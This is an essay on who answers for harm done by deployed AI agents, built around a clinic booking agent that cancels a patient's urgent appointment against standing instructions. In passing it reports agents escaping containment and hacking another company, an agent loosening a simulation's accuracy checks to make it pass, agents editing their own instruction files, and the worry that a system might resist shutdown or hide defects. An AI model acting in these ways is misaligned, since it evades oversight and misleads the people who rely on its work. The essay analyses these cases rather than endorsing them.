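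The clinic can largely avoid this dilemma by following a rule that permits the agent but requires the hard limit, and requires the clinic to compensate patients for the losses that still occur. Those losses average three cents a message. A patient could reasonably reject a rule that left her with the whole loss when protecting her would cost so little, and it's hard to see what objection the clinic could raise to the rule that protects her.

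This suggests that the clinic is to blame for running the agent without the limit, provided that the manager knew the risk or could easily have discovered it. If the clinic had installed the limit and tested the agent, she would have a good defense against the charge of carelessness. Some participants in the dice experiments of Köbis and colleagues may have kept their instructions vague so that they could profit from what the system then did. An operator who does this has less excuse than the clinic in either case.

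### Debts that remain after a justified act

A clinic that has done everything it ought to may still owe something. Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977) describes a hiker who is caught in an unexpected blizzard, breaks into a locked and empty cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker is justified and deserves no blame, yet almost everyone would agree that the hiker owes the owner for the damage.

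One explanation is that the owner kept a right to the cabin throughout the storm, and the hiker's need outweighed that right without cancelling it. Others think nobody has a right to keep a freezing stranger out of an empty building. They can still accept that the hiker should pay, because the hiker got all the benefit of the break-in and there is no reason the owner should bear the cost.

Suppose most of the clinic's receptionists are off with flu in the same week. The manager switches on the agent before anyone can install the limit, because otherwise hundreds of messages would go unanswered, some of them from people who need help quickly. She may well be right. If the agent then cancels Ms Smith's heart appointment, Ms Smith bears the harm from solving a problem that the clinic and all its patients shared. Like the hiker, the clinic made a justified choice that harmed someone else.

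Two differences between the cases might weaken the comparison. The first is that the hiker certainly damages the cabin, while the clinic only creates a chance of harm. But over a month of messages the clinic is almost certain to harm someone, and not knowing which patient it will harm is no more of an excuse than not knowing who owns the cabin. The second difference is more serious. The cabin's owner gets nothing from the break-in, whereas Ms Smith benefits from a clinic that answers its messages, which makes her a little more like the surgeon's patient. This could reduce what the clinic owes her, but probably not by much, since she never agreed to the risk and her share of the benefit is small compared with a lost appointment.

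A hiker can also be responsible for getting into the emergency. Backpacker, an outdoor magazine, reports the case of a lost hiker called Powers, who started a wildfire while trying to signal for help and ended up owing the government 300,000 dollars. His lawyers argued that he shouldn't be held accountable because he had lit his fires as a last resort. The judge disagreed and found that he had been "reckless and negligent in his preparation". He had no paper map, compass or torch, he relied on a phone app that was useless without a signal, and he was on the wrong trail. Lighting the fires may have been his best option by then, but his earlier choices had put him in that position. A clinic that dismissed its receptionists before testing the agent, and then pleaded that it had nobody else to answer the messages, would be more like Powers than like Feinberg's hiker.

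### Moral luck and taking responsibility

It may seem unfair that one operator should owe more than another who took exactly the same care. Philosophers call this problem *moral luck*, a phrase Bernard Williams introduced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), we constantly judge people for how things turned out. For example, we blame a murderer more than someone whose intended victim happened to trip as the bullet arrived. This practice conflicts with the principle that we can morally judge people only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control.

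Thomas Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck that affect what we judge people for: luck in how things turn out, in the circumstances people face, in the character they have and in the earlier causes of what they do. He thought that discounting all four would leave nothing to judge, and that the problem may have no solution. An operator's precautions mainly raise the problem of luck in how things turn out.

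Suppose two clinics launch the same agent with the same prompt on the same day, and in the first week one loses an urgent appointment and the other doesn't. Their managers have taken the same care, so if blame depends only on what people control, both managers deserve the same amount of blame.

Luck of this kind matters less as an operator handles more messages. Over a year each clinic can expect to lose 48 appointments, and the actual number will nearly always fall between 30 and 70. A manager may be lucky enough to get through her first week without a failure, but not the whole year. Luck still affects which patients lose their appointments and how badly they are harmed. One cancellation may delay a biopsy that finds cancer, while another delays a scan that finds nothing. An operator at this scale has less reason than a driver to say that an accident was simply bad luck.

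Luck matters more for the careful clinic that has installed the limit. Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought that the driver would and should still feel "agent-regret", which is different from a bystander's sorrow.

In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), the philosopher Susan Wolf considers two drivers who neglected to have their brakes checked. One kills a child who runs into the road, and the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks an impartial observer should blame them equally because they are equally at fault. But she imagines the driver who killed the child reasoning that thousands of people neglect their brakes, that he is no worse than they are, and that the death therefore has relatively little to do with him. What he says about his fault may be true, but most people would still find his attitude appalling.

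Wolf concludes that he lacks a virtue that has no name. People who have it are willing to take more responsibility for their actions and the consequences than a bystander could fairly assign to them. For example, they offer to pay for a vase they broke even if it isn't clear that they were at fault. Wolf also applies this to the head of an agency who accepts the blame for harm that the agency's practices caused. She says that the virtue has limits, since it would be odd for a mere witness to insist on paying for the vase, and that it lies in offering the right amount to the right person in the right way.

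Part of Wolf's argument concerns psychological health. She thinks that people who disown everything they didn't intend live less fully among others. This is hard to apply to a clinic, which may have no feelings. But a clinic can apologise, explain and offer to pay, and patients would find it disturbing if it responded to a cancelled biopsy by pointing out that its failure rate was below average.

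If accepting the consequences of faultless harm is only a virtue, the patient may not be entitled to it. Wolf compares it to generosity, which means giving more than justice requires, and a patient who is refused generosity can be disappointed without having been wronged. David Enoch (2012), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate but disagrees about what this implies for the role of luck. His claim is stronger than Wolf's. He holds that people can, by an act of will, make themselves responsible for something they weren't responsible for before, such as what their child did or the unforeseen consequences of their own actions, and that they sometimes have a moral duty to do so. On this view, a driver who shrugs off the accident has failed in that duty, even though he wasn't responsible for the accident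 itself.

In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) objects that the act of will is often unnecessary. Goetze describes a father whose teenage daughter has committed an armed robbery through no fault of his. If he does nothing for the victims, people will criticise him for failing to help or apologise, rather than for failing to take on a duty to do so, which suggests he had the duty all along.

Enoch replies that a lorry driver who never visits the injured child in hospital has refused to take responsibility, while one who visits once and never returns has taken it and then failed to live up to it. He argues that this distinction disappears if both drivers simply had a duty to visit several times. Goetze answers that it survives as a difference of degree, since one driver has done part of his duty and the other has done none of it. This answer seems adequate. A manager who promises Ms Smith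 a new appointment and then forgets has done slightly more than one who never calls, but she has also broken a promise, which explains why her failure feels different.

Goetze holds that what people owe depends on how closely their identity and choices connect them to an event. Identity and choices can each give rise to duties, some that people already have and others that they ought to take on, and people bear full blame where the connection is closest. The paper mentions autonomous systems only in passing and concentrates on parents, citizens and descendants. An operator's connection to its system seems at least as close as any of these. The clinic selected the agent, told it what to do, gave it access to the diary and benefits from its work. The father chose none of his daughter's decisions. If he owes something to her victims, it is hard to see how the clinic could owe Ms Smith nothing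 until it agreed to owe her something.

The political scientist Mark Bovens gives a more precise account of what it means to answer to someone. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a relationship in which one party has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to another, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. The paper adds that when a system exposes a whole group to a higher risk but harms only one member, it may be unclear whom the operator should answer to. Ms Smith should get an apology, another appointment and payment for what the cancellation cost her. Other patients with urgent appointments faced the same risk but lost nothing. The clinic doesn't owe them compensation, but it should tell them about the problem so that they can check their appointments and decide whether to phone next time.

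### Inevitable failure as an excuse

The manager may still feel that she shouldn't have to answer for an error nobody could have prevented. Software companies have long made a similar argument about bugs. Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, criticised this argument as one of four barriers to accountability that came with computers. Programmers described bugs as inevitable, natural hazards of any large system, and people came to accept the harm in exchange for what she called "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

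Nissenbaum was writing about programs that followed explicit rules, in which a programmer could in principle find and correct the faulty line. An agent that misreads "forget it" has no such line. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, acknowledge this difference. They write that calling an error a bug in 1996 may have been just a ploy to avoid blame, but that it is now more plausible to call certain errors an inherent part of machine learning. They think these errors still threaten accountability in the same way.

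One of their examples is an imaginary system that detects skin cancer and is 94 per cent accurate in testing. If it performs as promised, its developers can say that they expected every mistake. If it performs much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug. Either way, nobody has to answer for the patients whose cancers it missed.

Nissenbaum's criticism also applies to prompts, and in one respect more strongly, because the operator chose the arrangement that makes some failures inevitable. The clinic can't avoid the failures with a prompt alone, but the hard limit would prevent most of them. If only receptionists handled urgent appointments, the clinic would avoid all of the agent's failures, though not the receptionists'. The failures became inevitable only once the manager decided to run the agent in this way. That explains how her decision led to the harm, but it doesn't excuse her from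 answering for it.

The more confident a manager is that nobody could have prevented a language model's failures, the harder it also is for her to plead ignorance. If she says that all language models make mistakes, she is admitting that she expected this one to make them. A programmer in 1996, by contrast, might sincerely not have known that a particular bug existed.

Which errors count as unavoidable also changes. Cooper and colleagues point out that better tools can turn an unavoidable error into a negligent one. If booking software came with a switch that stopped automated agents from cancelling urgent appointments, a clinic that left the switch off would look careless, even if its agent failed no more often than before. An operator therefore needs to keep finding out, after launching the system, which failures it could now prevent.

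The excuse is partly right. When an operator has taken every sensible precaution, the next failure doesn't show that anyone was careless, and looking for a culprit would be unfair and probably useless. But someone still has to find Ms Smith another appointment, even if nobody is to blame for the cancellation.

### Whether operators would still take precautions

Someone might object that if the clinic has to answer for every lost appointment whatever it does, it has no reason to take precautions. Safeguards cost money, and an operator who gains nothing from them won't adopt them. On this view, it would be better to tell operators that reasonable care meets their responsibilities, since that would give them a reason to take it.

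The clinic's figures support the opposite conclusion. If the clinic compensates patients for all their losses, the hard limit saves it an average of 11,400 dollars a month. If writing a prompt discharged the clinic's duty, the patients would receive all of that benefit and the clinic would have no financial reason to install the limit. Telling operators that reasonable care is enough gives them no reason to do more than what counts as reasonable.

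Precautions also affect blame. A careful clinic can explain what it did and why, and can expect people to treat the failure as a misfortune, but only if they distinguish careful operators from careless ones. If patients and newspapers react with the same anger to every cancelled appointment, the manager gains little moral credit for having tested the agent, and she may reasonably conclude that it's safer to say nothing.

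The objection is stronger where most of the benefit goes to people other than the operator. A free clinic that uses an agent to reach patients who would otherwise get no care might not be able to afford to compensate every loss, even with excellent safeguards. If it shut the agent down, those patients would be worse off. As with the surgeon, it seems reasonable to expect less compensation from such an operator, but still to expect it to explain its failures and correct what it can.

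Holding operators answerable for harm could also discourage them from looking for failures. Patients who find their appointments missing may assume that they or a receptionist made a mistake, and never complain. A clinic that doesn't read its booking log will therefore learn of fewer failures and pay for fewer. The duty to answer for harm has to include a duty to look for it. A manager who finds a cancelled appointment in the log on Monday can still phone the patient and get her seen on Thursday.

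## Whether an AI system's autonomy excuses its operator

When the manager finds Ms Smith's cancelled appointment in the log, she may not know why the agent cancelled it. Nobody at the clinic told it to, and nobody could have predicted which patient or which day. The manager might conclude that the cancellation was the agent's doing and not the clinic's. A statute can stop a defendant from making this argument in court, but that would not settle whether it is a good moral excuse.

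### The argument from lost control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the excuse its best-known philosophical basis. The argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and had suitable control over what happened.
2. An ordinary machine's manual tells the operator what the machine will do. By switching it on she accepts responsibility for the results, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
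3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns down her house while using one properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For the third step, Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

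The third step only partly fits the clinic. Matthias is mainly worried about machines that go on learning in use, so that earlier tests no longer describe them. The model behind the booking agent stays the same until the developer updates it, so the clinic can test the same model its patients will meet. The model is still opaque in the way Matthias describes, since nobody can read what a neural network has learned and testers have to infer it from the network's behaviour. But he concedes in a footnote that we can't look into other people's heads either. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) makes a similar point about soldiers, whose decisions under stress have always been opaque, and adds that an AI system may leave a better record of the information it used. The clinic has always had to deal with its receptionists' mistakes, even though it couldn't see into their heads.

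A more serious problem is that Matthias's examples don't distinguish the person at the controls from the organisation that chose the machine. In one example, a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, when it falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. This is fair to the technician, but the agency chose to send the vehicle to Mars and knew about the delay. The vehicle it lost was also its own, whereas if nobody answers for a cancelled heart appointment, the loss falls on Ms Smith, not on society.

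Matthias considers whether knowing the failure rate would make a difference. He replies that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts running within 1 per cent of their best performance, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to answer the question of responsibility. Such a statistic doesn't help to predict who will be left waiting for a lift. But the manager had to decide whether to let the agent handle the clinic's messages, not whether to cancel Ms Smith's appointment, and the failure rate was the most useful thing she could have known for that decision.

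### Sparrow's killer robots

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime.

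If the programmers warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, those who used it anyway took on the responsibility. Sparrow thinks that even without a warning, the programmers become less responsible as the machine becomes more autonomous, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have left their care. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible when they do. But Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible for targets that a weapon really chooses for itself. He also thinks the machine itself can't be held responsible, because nobody could punish it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them, but too young to be fully responsible for what they do.

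This argument would not give the clinic's manager the excuse she wants. Sparrow believes that someone must be justly responsible for each death in war, and he concludes that it is unethical to use weapons if nobody can be justly responsible for the deaths they cause. If the manager borrowed his argument, she would have to explain why the clinic was using the agent at all. She could say that medical administration doesn't need such a strict rule, because losing an appointment is much less serious than being bombed. But she would then be saying that patients should accept losses for which nobody is responsible, and it is hard to see why they would agree.

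The booking agent also has far less autonomy than Sparrow's argument requires. He accepts that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon remains responsible for it, as with artillery. His objection to holding the officer responsible applies only when a machine acts on ends of its own. The booking agent misread a message while doing the job the clinic gave it.

Even a dramatic failure can occur while an AI system is pursuing the objective its operator assigned. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that no human had individually directed. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) objects to the claim that the agents "went rogue", since on the available evidence they were still pursuing their assigned objective. OpenAI had instructed them to attempt advanced hacking,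 made them less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

### The decision to deploy

Several philosophers reply to Matthias and Sparrow that the person in charge has enough control to be responsible, because she controls whether the machine runs. If the manager leaves the agent off, it cancels no appointments. She therefore controls whether patients lose appointments to it, even if she doesn't know which message will cause a cancellation, just as a general controls whether there is an attack without choosing where each soldier steps.

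This reply does not imply that parents are responsible for their adult children's crimes, although they too chose to have children knowing that some grow up to commit crimes. Parents eventually have to give up control over their children, who by then can answer for themselves. The clinic can withdraw the agent's access to the diary at any time, and until it does, the agent is still working for the clinic.

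The manager can be blamed only for switching the agent on, and only if she should not have taken that risk. But she is also answerable for the cancellation that followed, because Ms Smith needs another appointment and an explanation of how she lost the first one. An account of how the manager reached her decision in the spring would not be enough.

The reply depends on the operator having had a real choice. A receptionist whose employer tells her to work alongside the agent didn't choose it and can't change its permissions. If she fails to notice a cancellation the agent made overnight, she may have an excuse that the clinic doesn't.

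### How better training affects the excuse

Alignment training makes failures rarer, but the failures that remain may be harder to anticipate. If the developer made the agent a hundred times more reliable, so that it wrongly canceled an urgent appointment once in 500,000 messages, the clinic would see this happen about once every two years. Training would probably have removed the ordinary misreadings first, leaving failures caused by unusual combinations of circumstances. The manager could then say with more conviction that nobody foresaw the failure.

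Sparrow makes a similar point about child soldiers. He writes that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but might still kill someone else. A commander can infer from high reliability how often to expect the wrong result, but little about what that result will be.

However, people rarely need to foresee the exact course of events to be responsible for a harm. Suppose a school leaves a deep pond unfenced beside its playground, and a child falls in while running away from a goose. The head teacher can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't foresee the goose. She could foresee that a child might fall into the pond, and that was reason enough to put up a fence. If the pond had released a poisonous gas that nobody knew about, she would have a good excuse, because she could not have foreseen that kind of harm.

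Whether a harm was foreseeable in kind depends on how broadly we describe it. A description as broad as "something might go wrong" makes every harm foreseeable, while one as narrow as "the agent will take 'forget it' to mean 'cancel it'" makes almost none foreseeable. A sensible test is whether the operator could have worked out from the description what precaution to take. "The agent might cancel urgent appointments" passes this test because an operator could tell from it that the hard limit was needed.

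An operator can list the kinds of harm a system could cause from its permissions, without understanding how the model works. An agent that can write to a diary can cancel, postpone or double-book appointments, whatever the reason. An agent that can send messages can reveal private information to the wrong person. Better training makes each of these less likely but doesn't remove any of them from the list. The operator can therefore foresee the kind of harm just as well with the improved model as with the old one.

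The list will not cover everything. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI's system got out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A clinic could plead ignorance much more credibly if its booking agent broke into another company's computers than if the agent cancelled an appointment, although each publicized incident of this kind weakens that plea.

Better training does give the manager a stronger justification for running the agent. At one failure in 500,000 messages, patients together lose an average of 120 dollars a month instead of 12,000, and she can reasonably argue that this is a small risk for a useful service. But she is then admitting that she knew about the risk and thought it worth taking, not pleading ignorance. A long run without failures may also tempt the staff to stop reading the booking log. If the next cancellation then goes unnoticed until the patient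 arrives, the manager may be to blame for that even though the decision to use the agent was sound.

### Responsibility without control

Some replies to the responsibility gap don't depend on control over the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can assign responsibility prospectively, by working out what a person ought to do from now on. The clinic has a duty to prevent the next cancellation even if nobody was to blame for the last one. If the agent is hard to predict, the clinic has reason to watch it more closely and restrict it further. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates any gap, disagreeing both with pessimists who would halt the use of AI and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap.

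But duties to prevent future harm leave out part of what matters to Ms Smith. The clinic could install the hard limit the next morning, protect every future patient and still leave her to bear her own loss. To address that loss, its duties would also have to include repairing past harm.

The operator might instead be vicariously responsible, for something it set in motion but did not itself do. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict, but think he overlooks "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous robots do. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* examines whether someone could take on this responsibility simply by saying the right words.

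It seems doubtful that someone can become blameworthy just by agreeing to take responsibility. If a general signs a statement accepting responsibility for a robot's future conduct, and the robot then commits an atrocity that nobody could have foreseen, punishing the general looks like punishing someone merely for volunteering to take the blame. But such an agreement can create a duty to explain what happened and repair the harm, as when a neighbour promises to pay for any window that her visiting nephew breaks.

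An operator might still refuse to sign. In Goetze's example, a father owes something to his daughter's victims without having agreed to it, which suggests that a signature may be unnecessary. Matthias holds that the operator of an ordinary machine signals acceptance by putting it to work, but only for behaviour that the manual describes. Developers openly state that their models sometimes fail to follow instructions, so an operator who has been told this can hardly claim that such failures were undocumented.

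The comparison with people who answer for their subordinates has limits. The legal doctrine of superior responsibility can make commanders responsible for their subordinates' war crimes, but Spadaro points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that it requires a relationship between individuals, which controlling a weapon is not. A booking agent isn't a subordinate either. This hardly helps the clinic, however. An employee can ignore good instructions for reasons of her own, so people usually have more excuse for what their staff do than for what their equipment does.

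### Four gaps instead of one

Even if the AI system's autonomy fully excused the clinic from blame, the clinic would still be responsible in other ways. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is at least four problems, and that Matthias dealt only with culpability, their word for blame. The table applies their division to the clinic.

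| Gap | What is missing | Whether it arises at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Only if everyone involved took sensible precautions |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | In part: the manager can't explain why the model misread the message, but she can explain why it was able to cancel the appointment |
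| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Only if the clinic is a public body and can't find out enough about the agent from the company that supplies it |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | If nobody has the job of checking the booking log |

The clinic can address the last three gaps by keeping records that let it explain a cancellation, demanding information from its supplier, and putting a named person in charge of the log. If it does none of this, the gaps result from how it is run. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise point out, more generally, that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn.

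They also explain why a gap in culpability matters. People who can always avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm, their victims are less likely to be compensated, and those victims may look for a scapegoat. The first two dangers are smaller if the operator has to repair the harm regardless of blame. The third might be smaller too, since a patient who has received an apology and a new appointment has less reason to want a receptionist dismissed.

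John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let us embrace certain kinds of them. This is most plausible for choices in which every option wrongs someone. Suppose two patients need the last appointment before a holiday and their claims are equally strong. A receptionist who has to choose between them may feel guilty for weeks, and letting a machine choose could be a kindness.

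We can spare the receptionist that guilt and still expect the clinic to tell the patient who loses out how it allocates appointments and to help her find another appointment. And most of the agent's failures aren't tragic choices. When it cancelled Ms Smith's appointment, it could have left the appointment alone and wronged nobody.

### Whether the system itself can be responsible

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that alignment, which concerns whether a model will behave well, should not be confused with accountability, which concerns what happens when it doesn't. On this view, the agent would not take on any of the responsibility even if training made it more conscientious than most receptionists. A receptionist who keeps cancelling the wrong appointments may lose her job, and knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. If the agent makes similar mistakes,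 the developer may retrain the model or the clinic may switch it off, but the model has no career or professional standing to protect, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

An AI system can predict the consequences of its actions without having a stake in them. DeBardeleben describes an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen the accuracy requirements until the program finishes. It might correctly predict that this would hide a fault in the simulation and still do it, because the deployment rewarded finishing. A scientist who took the same shortcut would know that she might face consequences for it.

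He grants that future systems might care about their own survival or reputation, so that penalties would deter them. But he doubts that this would make them safer, since a system that wanted to survive might resist being shut down or hide its defects.

As DeBardeleben argues, an operator can't rely on the threat of consequences to keep a model careful. That doesn't prove a model could never be to blame, because we blame many people whom no penalty would have deterred. Sparrow's objection is more fundamental. He holds that we can hold something morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment must make it suffer in a way that moves us as a person's suffering does. Docking a machine's wages would achieve nothing unless the machine minded. If it did mind, we would have obligations towards it too, and sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put someone at risk.

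Yet we hold companies responsible even though they don't suffer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think that societies can separate the rights and duties that usually come together and give an AI system only the useful ones. Societies could then sanction a system without deciding whether it is conscious. Their precedent is maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest something similar for an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died.

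Making the agent itself responsible could be a good solution when nobody can find an owner, but the clinic is easy to find. The agent also has no money. If the clinic gave it an account with 5,000 dollars a month and told patients to claim from that, the money would still come from the clinic. Patients lose an average of 12,000 dollars a month, so most of their losses would go unpaid. The agent would appear to be responsible, but the main effect would be to cap what the clinic pays.

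The clinic has no feelings either, so it can't object to the comparison with companies merely because the agent has none. The more important difference is that the clinic can compensate Ms Smith and change how it handles appointments. The agent can write her an apology, but it can't decide to pay her or give up its access to the diary. A fluent apology may still draw her anger away from the clinic. Hellström, a computer scientist at Umeå University, argues that we should prepare for a future in which people blame robots for their actions.

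The clinic would still be answerable for what an AI agent did, even if the agent fully deserved the blame. The clinic already answers for its employees, who act autonomously. A receptionist who cancels an appointment out of spite can deserve all the blame, but the clinic still has to find the patient another appointment. Sparrow writes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, which may be true of blame but is clearly false of answerability.

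## How responsibility divides between developer and operator

The clinic is responsible for its agent, but it did not train the underlying model. When Ms Smith complains, the clinic's manager may fairly ask why the developer isn't involved. The manager could mean that the developer should also answer to Ms Smith, or that the clinic should be responsible for less. Making the developer answerable often doesn't reduce the clinic's responsibility, though people tend to assume it does.

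### What each party controls

Only the developer can retrain the model to change how it interprets a message. The clinic can lock its diary, which the developer has never seen. Each decision below is mainly the responsibility of one of them.

| Party | Decision | What depends on it at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training | How often the model takes "forget it" to mean "cancel it" |
| Developer | Testing before release | Whether anyone discovers that the model sometimes breaks standing instructions |
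| Developer | Disclosure | Whether the clinic hears about known weaknesses and about changes to the model |
| Operator | Task | Whether the agent deals with urgent appointments at all |
| Operator | Permissions | Whether the agent can cancel them |
| Operator | Prompt | Whether the agent has a clear instruction not to |
| Operator | Monitoring | Whether someone finds a cancellation before the patient arrives |
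| Operator | Stopping | Whether the agent keeps running after the first failure |

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also starts from control. More than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and industry worked on it, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They disagreed about how much to expect of developers. Some thought that a company whose model goes into thousands of products can guard only against general risks, such as invented facts or leaked data, and that the businesses using the model should deal with the rest. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models and should build in strong safeguards and tell customers more.

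Both views seem right about different parts of the clinic's problem. Nearly every customer needs a model that obeys a plain instruction never to do something, so the developer should train and test for that even if it knows nothing about medical bookings. Only the clinic can know that its receptionists sometimes forget to mark urgent appointments.

Real deployments don't always fit the table. A developer can cut off a customer who reaches the model over the internet, but not one who has downloaded a copy. Some operators train a model further on their own data, which makes them partly responsible for how it behaves. An operator can also lose control of its prompt. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) could edit the files containing their operating instructions.

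### When an operator may rely on a developer's assurances

Every business relies on its suppliers. The clinic doesn't check its thermometers against a laboratory standard, and nobody thinks it careless.

Suppose the developer told the clinic that, in tests with booking software, the model broke a standing instruction once in 50,000 messages. This claim is specific and concerns the kind of work the clinic had in mind. The developer could know whether it was true, while the clinic would have needed about 150,000 tests without a failure to confirm it. A manager who believed the claim had good reason to expect a failure only every two or three months. If the developer had made up the figure, it would deserve most of the blame for the manager's mistake about the failure rate.

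But she could not rely on that excuse for long. At the end of the first month, the booking log shows four forbidden cancellations. If the developer's figure were correct, the chance of four or more in a month would be about 1 in 1,300. Two or more would occur in about 6 per cent of months, so two might have been bad luck, but four should convince her that the figure doesn't describe her clinic. If she keeps the agent running unchanged, she can't use the developer's original figure to excuse the second month's losses.

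The assurance also would not have justified leaving out the hard limit. Even at one failure in 50,000 messages, the limit would save patients enough in under five months to cover a programmer's bill of 5,000 dollars. The manager could have worked this out even while fully believing the developer.

Many assurances are much vaguer, such as "enterprise-grade reliability", which the clinic can neither check nor rely on. There are also facts that no developer can vouch for, such as how clearly the clinic's records describe an appointment. An operator who treats a general claim about a model as a promise about how it will handle the operator's own diary is relying on something the developer never said.

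Developers also issue warnings, which are more useful when they are specific. If the clinic is warned that "the model sometimes treats hesitation as a request to cancel", it can make the agent ask the patient before cancelling anything. A warning that "the agent may take unexpected actions" gives the clinic no idea what precaution to take, other than not buying the agent. IMDA's working group worried that if every company could disclaim responsibility by announcing that bad outcomes are possible, end users would bear the burden. It thought developers should not overstate an agent's reliability and then protect themselves with sweeping disclaimers.

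A specific warning fulfills the developer's duty to inform and leaves the clinic with less excuse for ignoring the problem. But the developer should still have fixed the fault if it could easily have done so, just as a garage that sells a car with an honest note reading "brakes unreliable" should have repaired the brakes.

### Many hands and the fixed sum

The problem of many hands made it difficult to blame any one person for the Therac-25 overdoses, and it could easily arise at the clinic too. Suppose the developer's testers noticed that the model sometimes misread hesitant messages, but thought this too rare to delay the release. The booking software company gave every new account permission to delete. The clinic's programmer accepted the default settings. The manager ran 500 tests, saw no failures and launched the agent. Each did something fairly ordinary, and each can truthfully say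 that someone else could have prevented the cancellation.

IMDA's working group distinguished two difficulties in assigning responsibility. Finding out what happened may require training data, logs and code that belong to different companies. Even if everyone knew all the facts, it might still be unclear who is to blame, or in what proportion.

In a set of rules known as "Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts", the computer ethicist Keith Miller and his colleagues hold that a person's responsibility for a computing system doesn't shrink simply because more people become involved. They reject the idea, implied by the word "proportion", that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide.

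One person's carelessness does not reduce another's. For example, two nurses on a hospital ward must each check a dose before an injection. Both skip the check, and the patient receives ten times the right amount. Neither nurse is less careless because the other also skipped the check, and the same would be true if a pharmacist had also failed to make a required check.

Another person's conduct sometimes reduces someone's blame. If the first nurse falsely tells the second that she has already compared the dose with the chart, the second has a partial excuse because the lie changed what she had reason to believe, not because someone else is also to blame. The developer's invented failure rate would partly excuse the clinic's manager for the same reason. But if the developer merely trained the model badly, and the manager knew how often it failed, the developer's carelessness would not reduce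 her blame.

Compensation works differently because it is a fixed sum. If Ms Smith lost 3,000 dollars, she should receive 3,000 dollars in total, not 3,000 dollars from each careless party, so the parties have to divide the amount between them. But she needn't wait for them to agree on the split. The clinic can pay her and then ask the developer to contribute. IMDA's group considered a similar legal rule, under which one party would compensate the victim first and recover money from the others later.

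The clinic or the developer could pay the other's share of any compensation, but neither can give the other's explanation. The clinic can explain the permissions it chose, but only the developer can explain what it knew about hesitant messages.

### Moral crumple zones and agency laundering

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Blaming that person damages their reputation and protects the system's, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside.

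Suppose the clinic had made a receptionist responsible for checking everything the agent did. With 20,000 messages a month, she would have to read about 900 each working day. At 30 seconds a message, that would take seven and a half hours, and she would come across a forbidden cancellation once every five or six days. Almost anyone would miss some. The clinic should never have expected a person to do this job, so it would be unfair to blame her for Ms Smith's appointment.

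A small operator can be in a similar position. The clinic can't inspect the model's training, it probably accepted the developer's standard terms, and the developer may update the model without asking. The clinic could fairly complain if a newspaper blamed the clinic's carelessness and never mentioned the developer. IMDA's group expected companies with more money and legal expertise to shift liability to smaller ones that control less. This is a reason to examine what the developer did, but it doesn't excuse the clinic for the permissions, which the clinic controlled.

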